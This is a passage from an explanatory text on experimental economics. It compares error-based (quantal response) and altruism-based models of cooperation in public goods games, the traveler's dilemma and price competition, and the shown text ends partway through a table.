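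s = −3 + 0.10 × 6 = −2.4 cents.

Contributing everything is then exp(−25 × 2.4/19) times as likely as contributing nothing, or about 1 to 24. The model predicts a mean of 6.4 tokens, against 4.9 in the data. In the pair where a token costs 1 cent and brings the partner 12,

s = −1 + 0.10 × 12 = +0.2 cents.

Utility now rises slightly with each token, and contributing everything is 1.3 times as likely as contributing nothing. The predicted mean is 13.1, above half the endowment, and the actual mean was 14.5. The same calculation for every treatment gives:

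| Cost per token (cents) | Total gain to others (cents) | s (cents) | Predicted mean | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −2.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 in pairs, 4.9 in fours |
| 3 | 18 | −1.2 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.8 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.6 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 6 | −0.4 | 11.3 | 11.7 in pairs, 10.7 in fours |
| 1 | 12 | +0.2 | 13.1 | 14.5 in pairs, 10.6 in fours |
| 1 | 18 | +0.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

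With two parameters, the model fits the ten averages reasonably well, except for one bad miss where the partner gained only 2 cents. Setting α to zero raises the best-fitting μ to about 36 cents. The model then predicts contributions of 11.0 tokens at a cost of 1 cent and 8.2 at a cost of 3 cents, regardless of what the others receive, and the log-likelihood falls by about 10 points. A likelihood-ratio test clearly rejects this restriction, though the test treats each person's ten choices as independent.

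Altruism without error does badly too. Because utility is linear in x, a player who made no mistakes would contribute all 25 tokens when s is positive and none when it is negative. In fact 256 of the 320 choices lay between those extremes. (Some of them may have been deliberate compromises, which a model with linear utility has to count as noise.)

### What kind of generosity

People may give because they value what others receive (pure altruism) or because they enjoy the act of giving, whatever it achieves (warm glow). In the model, warm glow adds a fixed amount of utility for each contributed token, so it works like a discount on the cost, and the external return and group size have no effect. A model with warm glow and no altruism had a log-likelihood of −1020.2, hardly better than the −1021.2 of a model with error alone. The model with pure altruism had a log-likelihood of −1011.3. When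 Goeree and colleagues included both motives, the warm-glow estimate was slightly negative and not significant. An experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey with a different design supported warm glow instead.

Participants varied widely around the average α. Three contributed nothing in any treatment. If everyone had α = 0.10 and μ = 19 cents, the probability of a given person doing this would be less than one in a trillion. Separate estimates of α for the other 29 ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45 and averaged 0.12. Only one of the negative estimates was significant. The separate estimates fitted individual choices much better than the single α did, but about half of the gain in log-likelihood came from leaving out the three who never gave. The separate estimates fitted the treatment averages slightly worse.

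Linear altruism also wrongly predicts that people will give as much when a token brings one person 6 cents as when it brings three people 2 cents each, because predicted giving depends only on the total gain to others. In all three such comparisons, people gave more when one person received the whole amount. The difference was largest when the total gain was 12 cents per token. People gave 14.5 tokens when one person received all 12 cents and 10.6 when three people received 4 cents each.

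To allow for this, Goeree and colleagues tried a Cobb-Douglas utility function,

U = (1 − β) ln(own earnings) + β ln(total earnings of the others),

with an estimated β of 0.13. In logarithms, what matters is the proportion by which a contribution raises other people's earnings, and 6 cents is a larger proportion of one person's earnings than of three people's. The model predicts 14.0 and 11.9 tokens for the pair of treatments with the largest gap. Over all ten treatments its average squared error was 2.37, compared with 2.98 for the linear model, although the likelihoods were almost the same. It also has a useful property that the logit with linear payoffs lacks. Multiplying every payoff by ten adds the same constant to the utility of every action, so predicted choices don't change with the stakes.

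The researchers then used both sets of estimates to predict the choices of 12 new participants, who played in groups of two, four and twelve. The linear model overestimated how much contributions would rise from groups of four to groups of twelve, while the Cobb-Douglas model predicted the rise roughly correctly. The sample was very small, but this is a fairer test than the original fit because the models had not been fitted to these participants' choices.

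A third model, in which people dislike unequal earnings, did poorly. Its estimates implied that participants liked others to earn more even when the others were already ahead. Schneider and Shields found the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma, where unequal rewards were much easier to notice.

### Group size

With pure altruism, larger groups should contribute more at the same m, because each contribution helps more people. Error and warm glow predict no difference. Anderson and colleagues tested this with data from the last five rounds of ten-round games run by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams. They estimated α = 0.067 and μ = 0.026 dollars, each with a standard error of 0.001. When they added a warm-glow term, its estimate was negative and insignificant. Because these experiments varied m as a whole, altruism and warm glow were almost impossible to tell apart, and their estimates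 had a correlation of −0.98.

At m = 0.3, average contributions rose from 6 percent of the endowment in groups of 4 to 23 percent in groups of 10 and 58 percent in groups of 40. The endowment also changed, and pure error predicts a higher percentage when the endowment is smaller. The last two columns of the table below use the estimated μ, the first with α = 0 and the second with α = 0.067.

| Group size | Endowment | Observed | Error alone | Altruism plus error |
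|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 cents | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 10 | 25 cents | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| 40 | 50 cents | 58% | 7% | 63% |

The smaller endowment could therefore account for about half of the rise between groups of 4 and 10. No similar difference explains the result for groups of 40, where error alone predicts 7 percent.

The estimated μ of 2.6 cents is about a seventh of the 19 cents from the one-shot experiment. Participants in the repeated games had already played five rounds, and they had at most 62 cents at stake in a round instead of $1.25. Either difference could explain the lower noise, so neither estimate of μ can safely be applied to another experiment.

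The group-size effect disappeared at m = 0.75. The estimates predict that contributions at this value rise from 42 percent in groups of 4 to 56 percent in groups of 10, but Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, report averages of 50 and 46 percent over all ten rounds of Isaac and Walker's experiment. When Anderson and colleagues used only the data with m = 0.75, they found no sign of altruism. Repetition is probably not the only reason larger groups didn't contribute more. In the one-shot experiment, when both returns were 4 cents (so m was 0.8), pairs gave 12.4 tokens and groups of four gave 10.6.

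Nosenzo and colleagues ran their own ten-round experiment with 364 students in fixed groups. At m = 0.3, groups of eight contributed 23 percent and groups of four 11 percent. At m = 0.75, smaller groups contributed more, with 72 percent in pairs and 49 percent in groups of eight. In these high-return games, groups of every size started between 71 and 77 percent, but contributions then fell faster in the larger groups. The researchers suggest that a larger group raises contributions because each one does more good, but also lowers them because cooperation is harder to sustain. In their account, the first effect can add little when people already give a lot. The altruism-plus-error model includes only the first effect.

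If that is right, the positive effect should be clearer when groups change every round, because they then have no lasting cooperation to sustain. Jeffrey Carpenter reshuffled the groups in a 2007 experiment. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, contributions were higher in groups of ten than in groups of five, by 17 percentage points at m = 0.375 and 20 points at m = 0.75. The experiment had only 13 sessions, and whether the difference is significant depends on the statistical method.

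Linear altruism overpredicts contributions in very large groups. With α = 0.067, m = 0.3 and an endowment of 50 cents, it predicts that groups of 100 contribute 96 percent. The groups of 100 that Isaac, Walker and Williams studied contributed about 40 percent, no more than their groups of 40. Many of those participants earned course credit instead of cash, but the gap is large enough that people's concern for others almost certainly does not grow in proportion to group size.

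Large groups provide another way to separate cost from benefit. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play together for ten rounds. When m is very small, doubling it hardly changes the cost of contributing but doubles the benefit to others.

| Group size | m | Own loss per euro contributed | Change in utility at α = 0.10 | Average contribution |
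|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 75 cents | −58 cents | 27% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 96 cents | −56 cents | 23% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 96 cents | −72 cents | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 98 cents | −78 cents | 13% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 98 cents | −86 cents | 11% |

Raising m from 0.02 to 0.04 made contributing only 2 percent cheaper, but contributions rose by more than two thirds for both group sizes, which pure error cannot produce. The α of 0.10 from the American one-shot experiment puts the five treatments in nearly the right order. It also explains why a group of 100 with a tiny m gave about as much as a group of eight with a much larger m (the difference was not significant).

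Weimann and colleagues prefer the explanation that people contribute when it is obvious that everyone gains if all contribute. They measure how obvious this is by m − 1/N, the distance between m and the lowest value at which contributing benefits the group. This measure also ranks the five treatments correctly, so the ranking cannot distinguish between altruism and obviousness as explanations.

Meta-analyses give more consistent results for incentives than for group size. Nosenzo and colleagues cite Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments, which found a positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10 percent level, and a clearer effect of m. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, combined 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. They found more cooperation where individual and group interests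 conflicted less, but inconsistent evidence on group size.

That last result is weaker evidence against altruism than it seems. Jin and colleagues measured conflict by dividing the gain from universal cooperation over universal defection by the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. In the main regression of *Institutions and Cooperation*, group size had a coefficient close to zero once this measure was held constant. But at a fixed m, the measure rises with group size, so holding it constant means comparing small groups with larger ones that have a lower m, whereas altruism predicts more giving in larger groups when m is the same. The measure also can't separate altruism from error, because it combines what a cooperator loses with what others gain.

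### Why contributions fall

In most repeated public goods games, contributions start near half the endowment and decline. In the noisy-adjustment account of Anderson and colleagues, players drift towards higher payoffs, subject to random shocks. If the account includes altruism, players drift towards higher utility instead of more money, which explains why contributions fall in some groups but need not in others. By their estimates, with m = 0.3, each dollar contributed in a group of four lowers the contributor's utility by 64 cents, so contributions should fall towards 7 percent of the endowment. In a group of 40, each dollar raises utility by 8 cents, and contributions should rise from one half towards 63 percent.

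Part of the decline in contributions is too sudden for gradual adjustment to explain. In the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, pairs with m = 0.75 contributed 77 percent in the first round, stayed fairly steady from rounds two to nine, and fell to 27 percent in the tenth. Players who had been giving to keep their partner's goodwill have a reason to stop in the last round, whereas players who adjust gradually have no reason to change course then. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such motives, and note that in the data of Isaac, Walker and Williams, contributions depended more on how many rounds remained than on how many had passed.

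Restarts are a more serious difficulty. James Andreoni in 1988 and Rachel Croson in 1996 let participants finish the announced rounds and then told them there was time to play again. Contributions jumped back up. If contributions had fallen earlier because players were slowly learning that keeping tokens pays more, they should have resumed at the level where they stopped, since the announcement changed neither the payoffs nor what anyone had learned.

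In fixed groups, a restart gives players a new reason to build a reputation for cooperating. But contributions also jumped after a restart in groups that changed every round, where the adjustment model should fit best. Changing groups contributed more than fixed groups in Andreoni's experiment but less in Croson's. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people want to treat others as they hope to be treated, but admit that this idea is vague.

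Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter proposed in 2010 that many people contribute slightly less than they see others contribute, so each round's average lowers the next. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014), in *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, found support for this: contributions declined less when people were not told what other group members had done. Noisy adjustment does not obviously predict that, because in a linear game keeping a token earns more whatever the others do. Defenders of noisy adjustment could reply that people recognise this advantage only after seeing their own earnings fall behind, but that does not explain why they would forget it when the game restarts.

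## Experiments that move the selfish optimum or remove the other people

In the standard public goods game, nobody can contribute less than the selfish amount, so every mistake looks like generosity. The fitted models described so far separate mistakes from generosity only by assuming a particular form for each. Experimenters have separated them more directly in two ways, by moving the selfish optimum and by removing the other people.

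Some experiments move the selfish optimum, the contribution that earns a player the most money. If it lies in the middle or at the top of the range, people can contribute too little by mistake, which generosity doesn't explain. Other experiments replace a player's partners with a computer. Contributions then benefit no other participant, so any that remain must come from error, misunderstanding or habit.

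### An optimum inside the range

An experimenter can move the optimum away from zero by making each extra unit of the public good worth less than the last. Anderson and colleagues analyse a game in which player i earns

ω − xᵢ + mX − kX²,

where X is the total contribution of all n players and k is positive. An extra unit costs its contributor 1 and returns m − 2kX, so selfish players want the total to reach

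X* = (m − 1)/(2k).

Here m must be above 1, or no selfish player would contribute. If all players contribute equally, each gives x* = X*/n.

Because payoffs are now quadratic, the logit density is a normal curve cut off at zero and at the endowment, with its peak at

T = X* − (n − 1)E,

where E is what each of the others contributes on average. In equilibrium, E is also the mean of this curve. The cut removes more of the curve on the side where the limit is closer to the peak, so the mean lies between the peak and the midpoint of the range.

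The mean contribution E must therefore lie between the optimum x* and half the endowment. Suppose x* is below half. If E were x* or less, the peak would be at x* or higher, so the mean would have to be above x*, a contradiction. If E were half the endowment or more, the peak would be below x* and the mean below half, again a contradiction. The same argument works in reverse when x* is above half.

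Mark Isaac and James Walker ran games with an endowment of 62 tokens and selfish optima of 0, 12, 31 and 50. Anderson and colleagues report that average contributions stayed close to 31 when that was the optimum, and were between 31 and the optimum when it was 12 or 50. The game with an optimum of 50 is the most informative, because altruism would push contributions above 50 and so can't explain why they were lower.

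When the selfish optimum is below the midpoint, error and altruism both raise contributions. Claudia Keser ran a version with an optimum of 7 tokens out of 20, and contributions averaged 8.9 in the last five of 25 rounds. Keser argued that error could not explain the excess, because errors in both directions should cancel out. In the logit model, they need not cancel, because there is more room to err upwards. But for error alone to produce an average of 8.9, the model needs so much noise that people would contribute all 20 tokens a third as often as they contribute 7.

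The result about averages is not specific to QRE either. If some players chose completely at random and the rest chose the optimum, the average would also lie between the optimum and the midpoint.

### When giving sometimes pays

In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) gave each participant chances to make both kinds of error. Forty-eight economics students in Barcelona played in groups of four, with nine tokens each per round. A contributed token paid every group member V points, where V was 6 or 10. A kept token paid its owner r points, and the computer drew a new r between 1 and 20 for each student in each round. A selfish student should contribute when r is below V and keep her tokens when it is above.

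The single threshold that misclassified the fewest choices was exactly V. Individual thresholds were spread almost symmetrically around V, so about as many students held back when giving would have earned them money as gave when it lost them money. Most students were also fairly consistent. In 60 percent of the ten-round sequences, the student's own threshold misclassified fewer than a tenth of the decisions.

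Contributions averaged 3.58 tokens in both the first and the second five rounds. But when Palfrey and Prisbrey excluded the decisions in which contributing paid more than keeping, the usual decline appeared. Over time, students made fewer mistakes of two kinds: contributing tokens when keeping them paid more, and keeping tokens when contributing them paid more. A standard game shows only the drop in the first kind, which looks like falling generosity.

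Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, found more sign of generosity among students at the California Institute of Technology. The students kept tokens only 4 percent of the time when giving paid more, but they gave 36 percent of the time when keeping a token paid 1.4 times as much as giving it. Symmetric errors would not normally produce such a gap. In the published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), Palfrey and Prisbrey attribute the gap to a warm glow that varies between people and is small on average, and they reject pure altruism. Anderson and colleagues put the estimated warm glow at about 2.2 points per token, or 1.6 for experienced players.

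This seems to contradict their own estimate, which was all altruism and no warm glow. But Anderson and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly illusory, because the two accounts differ little in practice. With a warm glow of 2.2 points, a player contributes when r is below V + 2.2. With the altruism estimate and three partners, she contributes when r is below about 1.2V. They find only three combinations of r and V in the experiment for which these rules give clearly different predictions. In two of them r is very close to the warm-glow threshold, and in the third the player had less than 2 cents at stake.

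How far the low level of generosity carries over to ordinary public goods games is less clear. In 46 percent of the sequences at Caltech, a student made only choices that a selfish player would have made, compared with 9 percent in similar games by Isaac and Walker. When Palfrey and Prisbrey gave everybody the same fixed r in their own laboratory, the usual pattern of high and declining contributions returned. Something about private values that change reduces giving. Palfrey and Prisbrey suspected that such values keep players from recognizing kindness and returning it, but revealing everyone's values made no difference.

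Other researchers have moved the selfish optimum to full contribution. When Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues did this in 2010, cooperation rose but stayed incomplete, according to their abstract, which appears in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Toichiro Yamaguchi found contributions of only 58 percent in a similar Japanese experiment, according to Palfrey and Prisbrey. Neither self-interest nor generosity explains why people hold back in such a game. Rivalry might, because a contribution earns the other members more than it earns the contributor, and Kümmerli's participants saw their group mates as competitors. Kümmerli and colleagues favour an explanation based on imperfect behaviour, in which psychological drives keep people away from both extremes.

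### Fast choices

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decide quickly in public goods games contribute more, and concluded that generosity is intuitive. But when the selfish optimum is zero, the same pattern would appear if quick deciders made more mistakes. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016), in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, tested this by placing the selfish optimum either below or above the midpoint, while keeping the best contribution for the group above that optimum.

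Fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the optimum was low and less when it was high. Their contributions were indistinguishable between the two games, while slow deciders gave much more when the optimum was high. Fast deciders also more often chose amounts that reduced both their own earnings and the group's. Some of them gave everything, which might have been extreme generosity. Recalde and colleagues therefore changed the payoffs so that giving everything harmed the whole group, and fast deciders still did it more often than slow ones.

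The same reversal occurred in a simpler game where every token earned a constant return and full contribution was the optimum, so complicated payoffs probably didn't cause it. People who decide quickly may still be generous, but these results make their high contributions in the standard game poor evidence of it.

### Playing without other people

Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), compared 20 students who played in groups of four with 32 who each played with three computers. Everyone had 50 tokens a round, worth a cent each if kept, and m was 0.5. The computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and the students playing with them saw the total before choosing.

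Over ten rounds, students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens to groups of people and 28.6 percent to groups of computers. Houser and Kurzban divide the second figure by the first and attribute 54 percent of cooperation to confusion. Contributions to computers fell from 46 to 14 percent, while those to people fell only from 62 to 51 percent, so they conclude that declining confusion can account for the entire decline in contributions to people.

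Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, kept human groups but removed the benefit of helping the other members. In one condition, players received money according to how their earnings ranked within a group of five, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but cooperation could no longer increase the group's total pay. Another condition showed players their rank but paid them normally, because the information alone might change behaviour.

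Players gave something in 72 percent of choices in the ordinary game, 57 percent when they saw their rank and 26 percent when rank determined their pay. Andreoni attributes the 26 percent to confusion and the drop from 57 to 26 percent to kindness. The drop from 72 to 57 percent could be either. By this method, confusion explains between 33 and 57 percent of cooperation, averaged over rounds. The lower estimate falls from 81 percent in the first round to 14 percent in the last. Unlike Houser and Kurzban, Andreoni suggests that much of the later decline in cooperation comes from people whose kindness was not returned.

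Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, used one-shot games, which leave less room for confusion. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned £5 if both cooperated and £1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned £7 and the cooperator nothing. Some students played against each other. Others played against a choice that an earlier participant had made, knowing that this person would receive nothing from the new game. Cooperation was 27 percent (12 of 44) among students who played each other and 22 percent (11 of 49) among those who played against an earlier choice.

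| Experiment | Measure of cooperation | With other people | With no one to benefit | Share attributed to confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban | Tokens contributed | 53% | 29% | 54% |
| Andreoni | Choices to give anything | 72% | 26% | 33% to 57% |
| Cox and colleagues | Choices to cooperate | 27% | 22% | 82% |

The 82 percent is one rate divided by the other, and it is very imprecise. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, and because there were so few participants, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 13 percentage points to a fall of 22 when there is no human partner. The results are therefore compatible with Houser and Kurzban's 54 percent. Cox and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least a thousand people per treatment to reliably detect a difference this small.

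All these shares depend on the assumption that people are equally confused in both conditions. Houser and Kurzban think their computer game made the incentives clearer, which would lead them to underestimate confusion. On the other hand, some people may have contributed to avoid looking greedy to the experimenters, or because they didn't believe the instructions. Houser and Kurzban's human groups also stayed together for ten rounds, so some of what they count as social motives could be strategic.

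Payment by rank may itself have confused people. It can also cause kindness to be misclassified, as happened with one participant who gave away all his tokens to "give others a chance". Andreoni's estimate depends on counting choices instead of tokens. The contributions he can clearly attribute to kindness are 23 percent of the total when measured in tokens, roughly half the share he gets by counting choices.

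Payment by rank also makes mistakes more expensive, which could account for some of the drop in contributions that Andreoni attributes to kindness. When everyone else gives nothing, contributing a single token costs 15 cents under rank payment, because the contributor falls from a five-way tie to last place. The same token costs half a cent in the ordinary game. In QRE, people err less when errors cost more, so they would make fewer small contributions under rank payment even if nobody contributed out of kindness.

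Houser and Kurzban's design avoids this problem because a token costs half a cent in both conditions. The pure-error model predicts no difference between the conditions, so the 24-point gap is evidence against it. But their 54 percent doesn't correspond to a share of contributions in the altruism-plus-error model. With a precision of 11.6 per dollar, that model matches the average contribution to computers if α has no effect there, and the average contribution to people if α is 0.37. Removing altruism from the model lowers contributions to people to 29 percent, while removing error raises them to 100 percent, because every token is worth giving for someone with that α. Error increases contributions among selfish players and reduces them among sufficiently generous ones, so the two effects don't add up to the observed total.

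### Costly mistakes or plain misunderstanding

In these experiments, "confusion" covers anything that makes people give when nobody benefits. QRE requires errors that become rarer as they cost the player more. But someone who has misunderstood the game may cooperate just as often when cooperating is expensive.

In Palfrey and Prisbrey's results at Caltech, giving declined smoothly as it became more expensive, which looks like the kind of error QRE describes. Giving fell from 36 percent when a kept token was worth 1.4 times a contributed one to 27 percent at 1.5 times. At 3.33 times, it was about as rare as the 4 percent of choices that made no sense under any theory. But a single threshold explained every choice in 70 percent of the ten-round sequences, so much of the decline in the average must come from differences between people's thresholds rather than from individuals erring less as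 the cost rose.

Cox and colleagues' data show the same contrast. Their participants also chose in two easier games, with T reduced to £5 and £3. When T is £3, cooperating earns more on average if the other player is likely to cooperate. The table gives the choices of participants without a human partner, and the choices that logit errors predict with λ = 0.9 per pound if these participants correctly guessed how often the earlier players had cooperated.

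| Payoff from defecting against a cooperator | Observed cooperation | Pure error |
|---|---|---|
| £7 | 22% | 24% |
| £5 | 45% | 39% |
| £3 | 78% | 78% |

One λ fits all three averages well. But of the 11 people who cooperated in the £7 game, 8 also cooperated in the other two games, whereas independent errors would produce only about 3. Those eight seem more likely to have had a fixed habit or misunderstood the game than to have made the same choice three times by chance. The numbers are small, but the consistent cooperators that Gächter and colleagues found are also hard to explain by independent errors.

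In the experiments by Recalde and colleagues, moving the optimum hardly changed what the fast deciders gave, so their behavior is even further from payoff-sensitive error. A QRE that lets precision vary between subjects could assign them a λ close to zero, but that amounts to saying that they ignored the payoffs. Recalde and colleagues suggest that these subjects were unwilling to spend mental effort for the money on offer.

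In Houser and Kurzban's computer condition, the first-round average contribution of 46 percent is close to what random choice would give. To match the fall to 14 percent, λ has to rise about fifteenfold in ten rounds. Learning could produce that rise. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions declined most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they saw what others gave. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion from 237 published games. But QRE does not predict how fast λ should rise, and learning does not explain why contributions jump after a restart.

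Contributions did not rise with m in the one-shot games of *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*. This result is hard to explain with either payoff-sensitive error or altruism. A very low λ would hide the effect, but it would also spread choices almost evenly over the range, which did not happen.

Only 2.8 percent of those participants said they had not fully understood the task, though people who misunderstand a game may not know it. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study whose participants had to answer a quiz on the payoffs correctly before starting. In one of its two experiments, 74 percent then got a different comprehension question wrong. Many of the experiments described earlier also required participants to pass a quiz, but people who pass may be able to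 calculate payoffs without having noticed which choice earns the most.

Different kinds of confusion can produce the same average contribution. The 28.6 percent that students gave when playing with computers could mean that all of them made logit errors with the same λ, or that 57 percent chose at random and the rest gave nothing. About 6 percent of choices should be exactly zero in the first case, compared with 44 percent in the second. If the experimenter raised the return to the contributor while the partners remained computers, contributors would lose less money, so contributions would rise under logit errors but stay the same under random choice.

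## Games in which other people's errors change one's own best choice

In a prisoner's dilemma or a linear public goods game, other people's mistakes may change how much a selfish player loses by cooperating, but they never make cooperating the better choice. In some other games, if other players sometimes choose a high option by mistake, choosing high becomes sensible, which gives the others reason to choose higher too. The ceiling of one half on selfish players' rate of cooperation then no longer applies. The equilibrium condition, which made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, accounts for much of the prediction in these games.

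### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the traveler's dilemma in 1994 with a story about an airline that loses two identical antiques and asks their owners to claim compensation separately. The bonus for the lower claim and the penalty for the higher one are both k. In the version described here, claims run from 80 to 200 cents. A player who claims x when her partner claims y receives

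- x + k if y is higher than x,
- x if the claims are equal,
- y − k if y is lower than x.

Suppose both players plan to claim 200. Either could claim 199 instead and receive 199 + k, which is more than 200 if k is above 1. A claim of 200 is never better than 199, so a selfish player has no reason to make it. If both players know this, 199 becomes the highest claim either can expect, and claiming 198 is better than matching it. Repeating the argument brings both claims down to 80, the only Nash equilibrium. Holt points out in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* that the size of k does not affect this argument as long as k exceeds the smallest possible undercut.

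The argument depends on a partner who never errs. Against a partner who is equally likely to claim any amount, 80 earns 80 + k, and 200 earns the partner's average claim of 140 minus k:

| | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 80 | 90 | 130 |
| Claim 200 | 130 | 90 |

With the low k, a selfish player should therefore claim a lot from an error-prone partner. Raising her claim by a cent earns her another cent if her partner's claim is higher still, but costs her 2k if it takes her past her partner's claim. If G(x) is the probability that the partner claims less than x, and g(x) is the density of the partner's claims at x, the expected gain for each extra cent is

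1 − G(x) − 2k g(x).

Against the random partner, raising one's claim increases the expected payoff until the claim reaches 200 − 2k, so the best claim is 180 when k is 10 and 100 when k is 50. Errors spread claims out, which makes g(x) small and higher claims safer.

Holt uses a spreadsheet to show how the effect of errors builds up. Players choose among 13 claims, from 80 to 200 in steps of 10, with logit errors and an error parameter μ of 10 cents. They start by believing that their partner will claim 80. If k is 10, claiming 80 earns 80 and every other claim earns 70, so 80 is exp(1), or 2.7, times as likely as any other single claim. But there are twelve other claims, so players choose 80 only 18 percent of the time, and the average claim is 133. Players then expect claims like these and respond to them, and the process repeats. If k is 50, 80 starts out exp(5), or 148, times as likely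 as each alternative, so claims move very little from 80.

| | Average claim, k = 10 | Average claim, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 80 | 80 |
| First response | 133 | 85 |
| Second response | 166 | 86 |
| Third response | 175 | 87 |
| Equilibrium | 178 | 87 |

The noise is the same in both columns. At the low k, it moves the average claim from one end of the range to well past the midpoint of 140. Independent errors around the Nash equilibrium would never do this. The 10-cent steps slightly exaggerate the effect, because undercutting by 10 cents gains nothing when k is also 10. If players can claim any amount, the average claim in the quantal response equilibrium is about 173.

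### What players claim

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt published the best-known experiment in 1999. They used six values of k, from 5 to 80 cents. Each session had about 10 to 12 participants, who played ten rounds with a randomly chosen partner in each. The researchers estimated a μ of 8.3 cents (standard error 0.5), or a precision of about 12 per dollar. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports the average claims in the last three rounds. The table compares these averages with the logit equilibrium at that μ when players can claim any amount.

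| k (cents) | Observed average claim | Logit equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 183 | 80 |
| 10 | 186 | 174 | 80 |
| 20 | 119 | 149 | 80 |
| 25 | 138 | 133 | 80 |
| 50 | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| 80 | 81 | 88 | 80 |

With one parameter, μ, and without assuming generosity, the model explains why claims ended near the bottom of the range when k was high and near the top when it was low. Its predictions are furthest off at k = 20, where claims were 30 cents lower than predicted and also lower than at k = 25. A logit model with one μ cannot produce that reversal, but it could be due to chance, since people in a small session influence one another's later claims. By smaller amounts, predictions are too low at the two smallest values of k and too high at the two largest, so people responded to k even more strongly than the model implies.

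Inexperience does not explain the high claims well. When k was 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. When k was 80, the average began near 120 and fell almost to 80. Players were learning in both cases, but when k was 5 they moved away from the Nash equilibrium.

Low claims can also reduce a player's earnings. Holt describes an online version with k = 10 in which visitors play against law students' earlier claims, which averaged around 180. A Nobel prize-winning economist kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than a law student who had faced the same claims.

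Goeree and Holt also ran a one-shot version, in which 50 students made claims between 180 and 300 cents. Each student played once with k = 180 and once with k = 5, with other games in between. When k was 180, the average claim was 201 cents, and close to 80 percent of students claimed the minimum. When k was 5, the average was 280 cents, and roughly the same share claimed the maximum.

The estimate from the repeated game, μ = 8.3, can be tested on these new data. At that value, the logit equilibrium has an average claim of about 283 when k is 5 and 183 when k is 180. The low-k prediction is very close to the observed average, but the individual claims differ considerably from the model's. In equilibrium, only about a third of claims should fall within 10 cents of the maximum. So many students chose the maximum that they probably recognised it as the obvious cooperative claim, rather than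 arriving at it through a noisy comparison of payoffs. When k was 180, people claimed more than the model predicts.

Correct beliefs are also a strong assumption in one-shot play. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites a one-shot experiment in which 38 of 45 game theorists claimed between 90 and 100. The paper treats this as cooperation, but someone who understands the undercutting argument might equally make such a claim if she doubts that others will follow it. In a traveler's dilemma without feedback, described in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), players differed in how far they reasoned about one another, whereas QRE gives everyone the same, correct expectations.

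Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested the role of expectations more directly by varying each player's k separately. A player's own k determines what she loses by claiming too much. Her partner's k doesn't appear in her payoffs at all, so if she is selfish it can affect her claim only through what she expects him to do. In Holt's version of the game, with μ still at 10, the logit equilibrium gives these average claims:

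| | Partner's k = 10 | Partner's k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Own k = 10 | 178 | 151 |
| Own k = 50 | 122 | 87 |

Raising both values of k lowers the average claim by 91 cents, and raising only a player's own k lowers it by 56 cents. The remaining 35 cents come from feedback through beliefs.

The experiment found less feedback than QRE predicts. A higher k for the partner lowered claims when a player's own k was low, as predicted, but had no significant effect when her own k was high. The change in her own k accounted for the whole effect of changing both. This is not a decisive failure, because Becchetti and colleagues used different values of k, and the predicted effect would be smaller if claims were already close to the minimum. A more serious problem is that people did not predict claims accurately when the two players had different values of k. People seem to respond to the cost of their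 own mistakes much as QRE assumes, but to anticipate other people's responses less well. Becchetti and colleagues attribute much of the change in claims to risk aversion, which the basic logit model leaves out.

### Price competition

Sellers who compete on price face similar incentives. Goeree and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Capra and others in which two sellers with no costs each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit. The other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction α of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60, for any α below 1.

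Against a rival who sets prices at random, a seller who raises her price gains revenue if she is still the cheaper one, but loses a share 1 − α of her sales if she passes her rival's price. Her best price is

160 / (2 − α),

which is 89 when α is 0.2 and 133 when α is 0.8. As in the traveler's dilemma, a rival's errors are a good reason to aim high only if being the higher of the two isn't too costly.

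| α | Nash equilibrium | Logit equilibrium | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|
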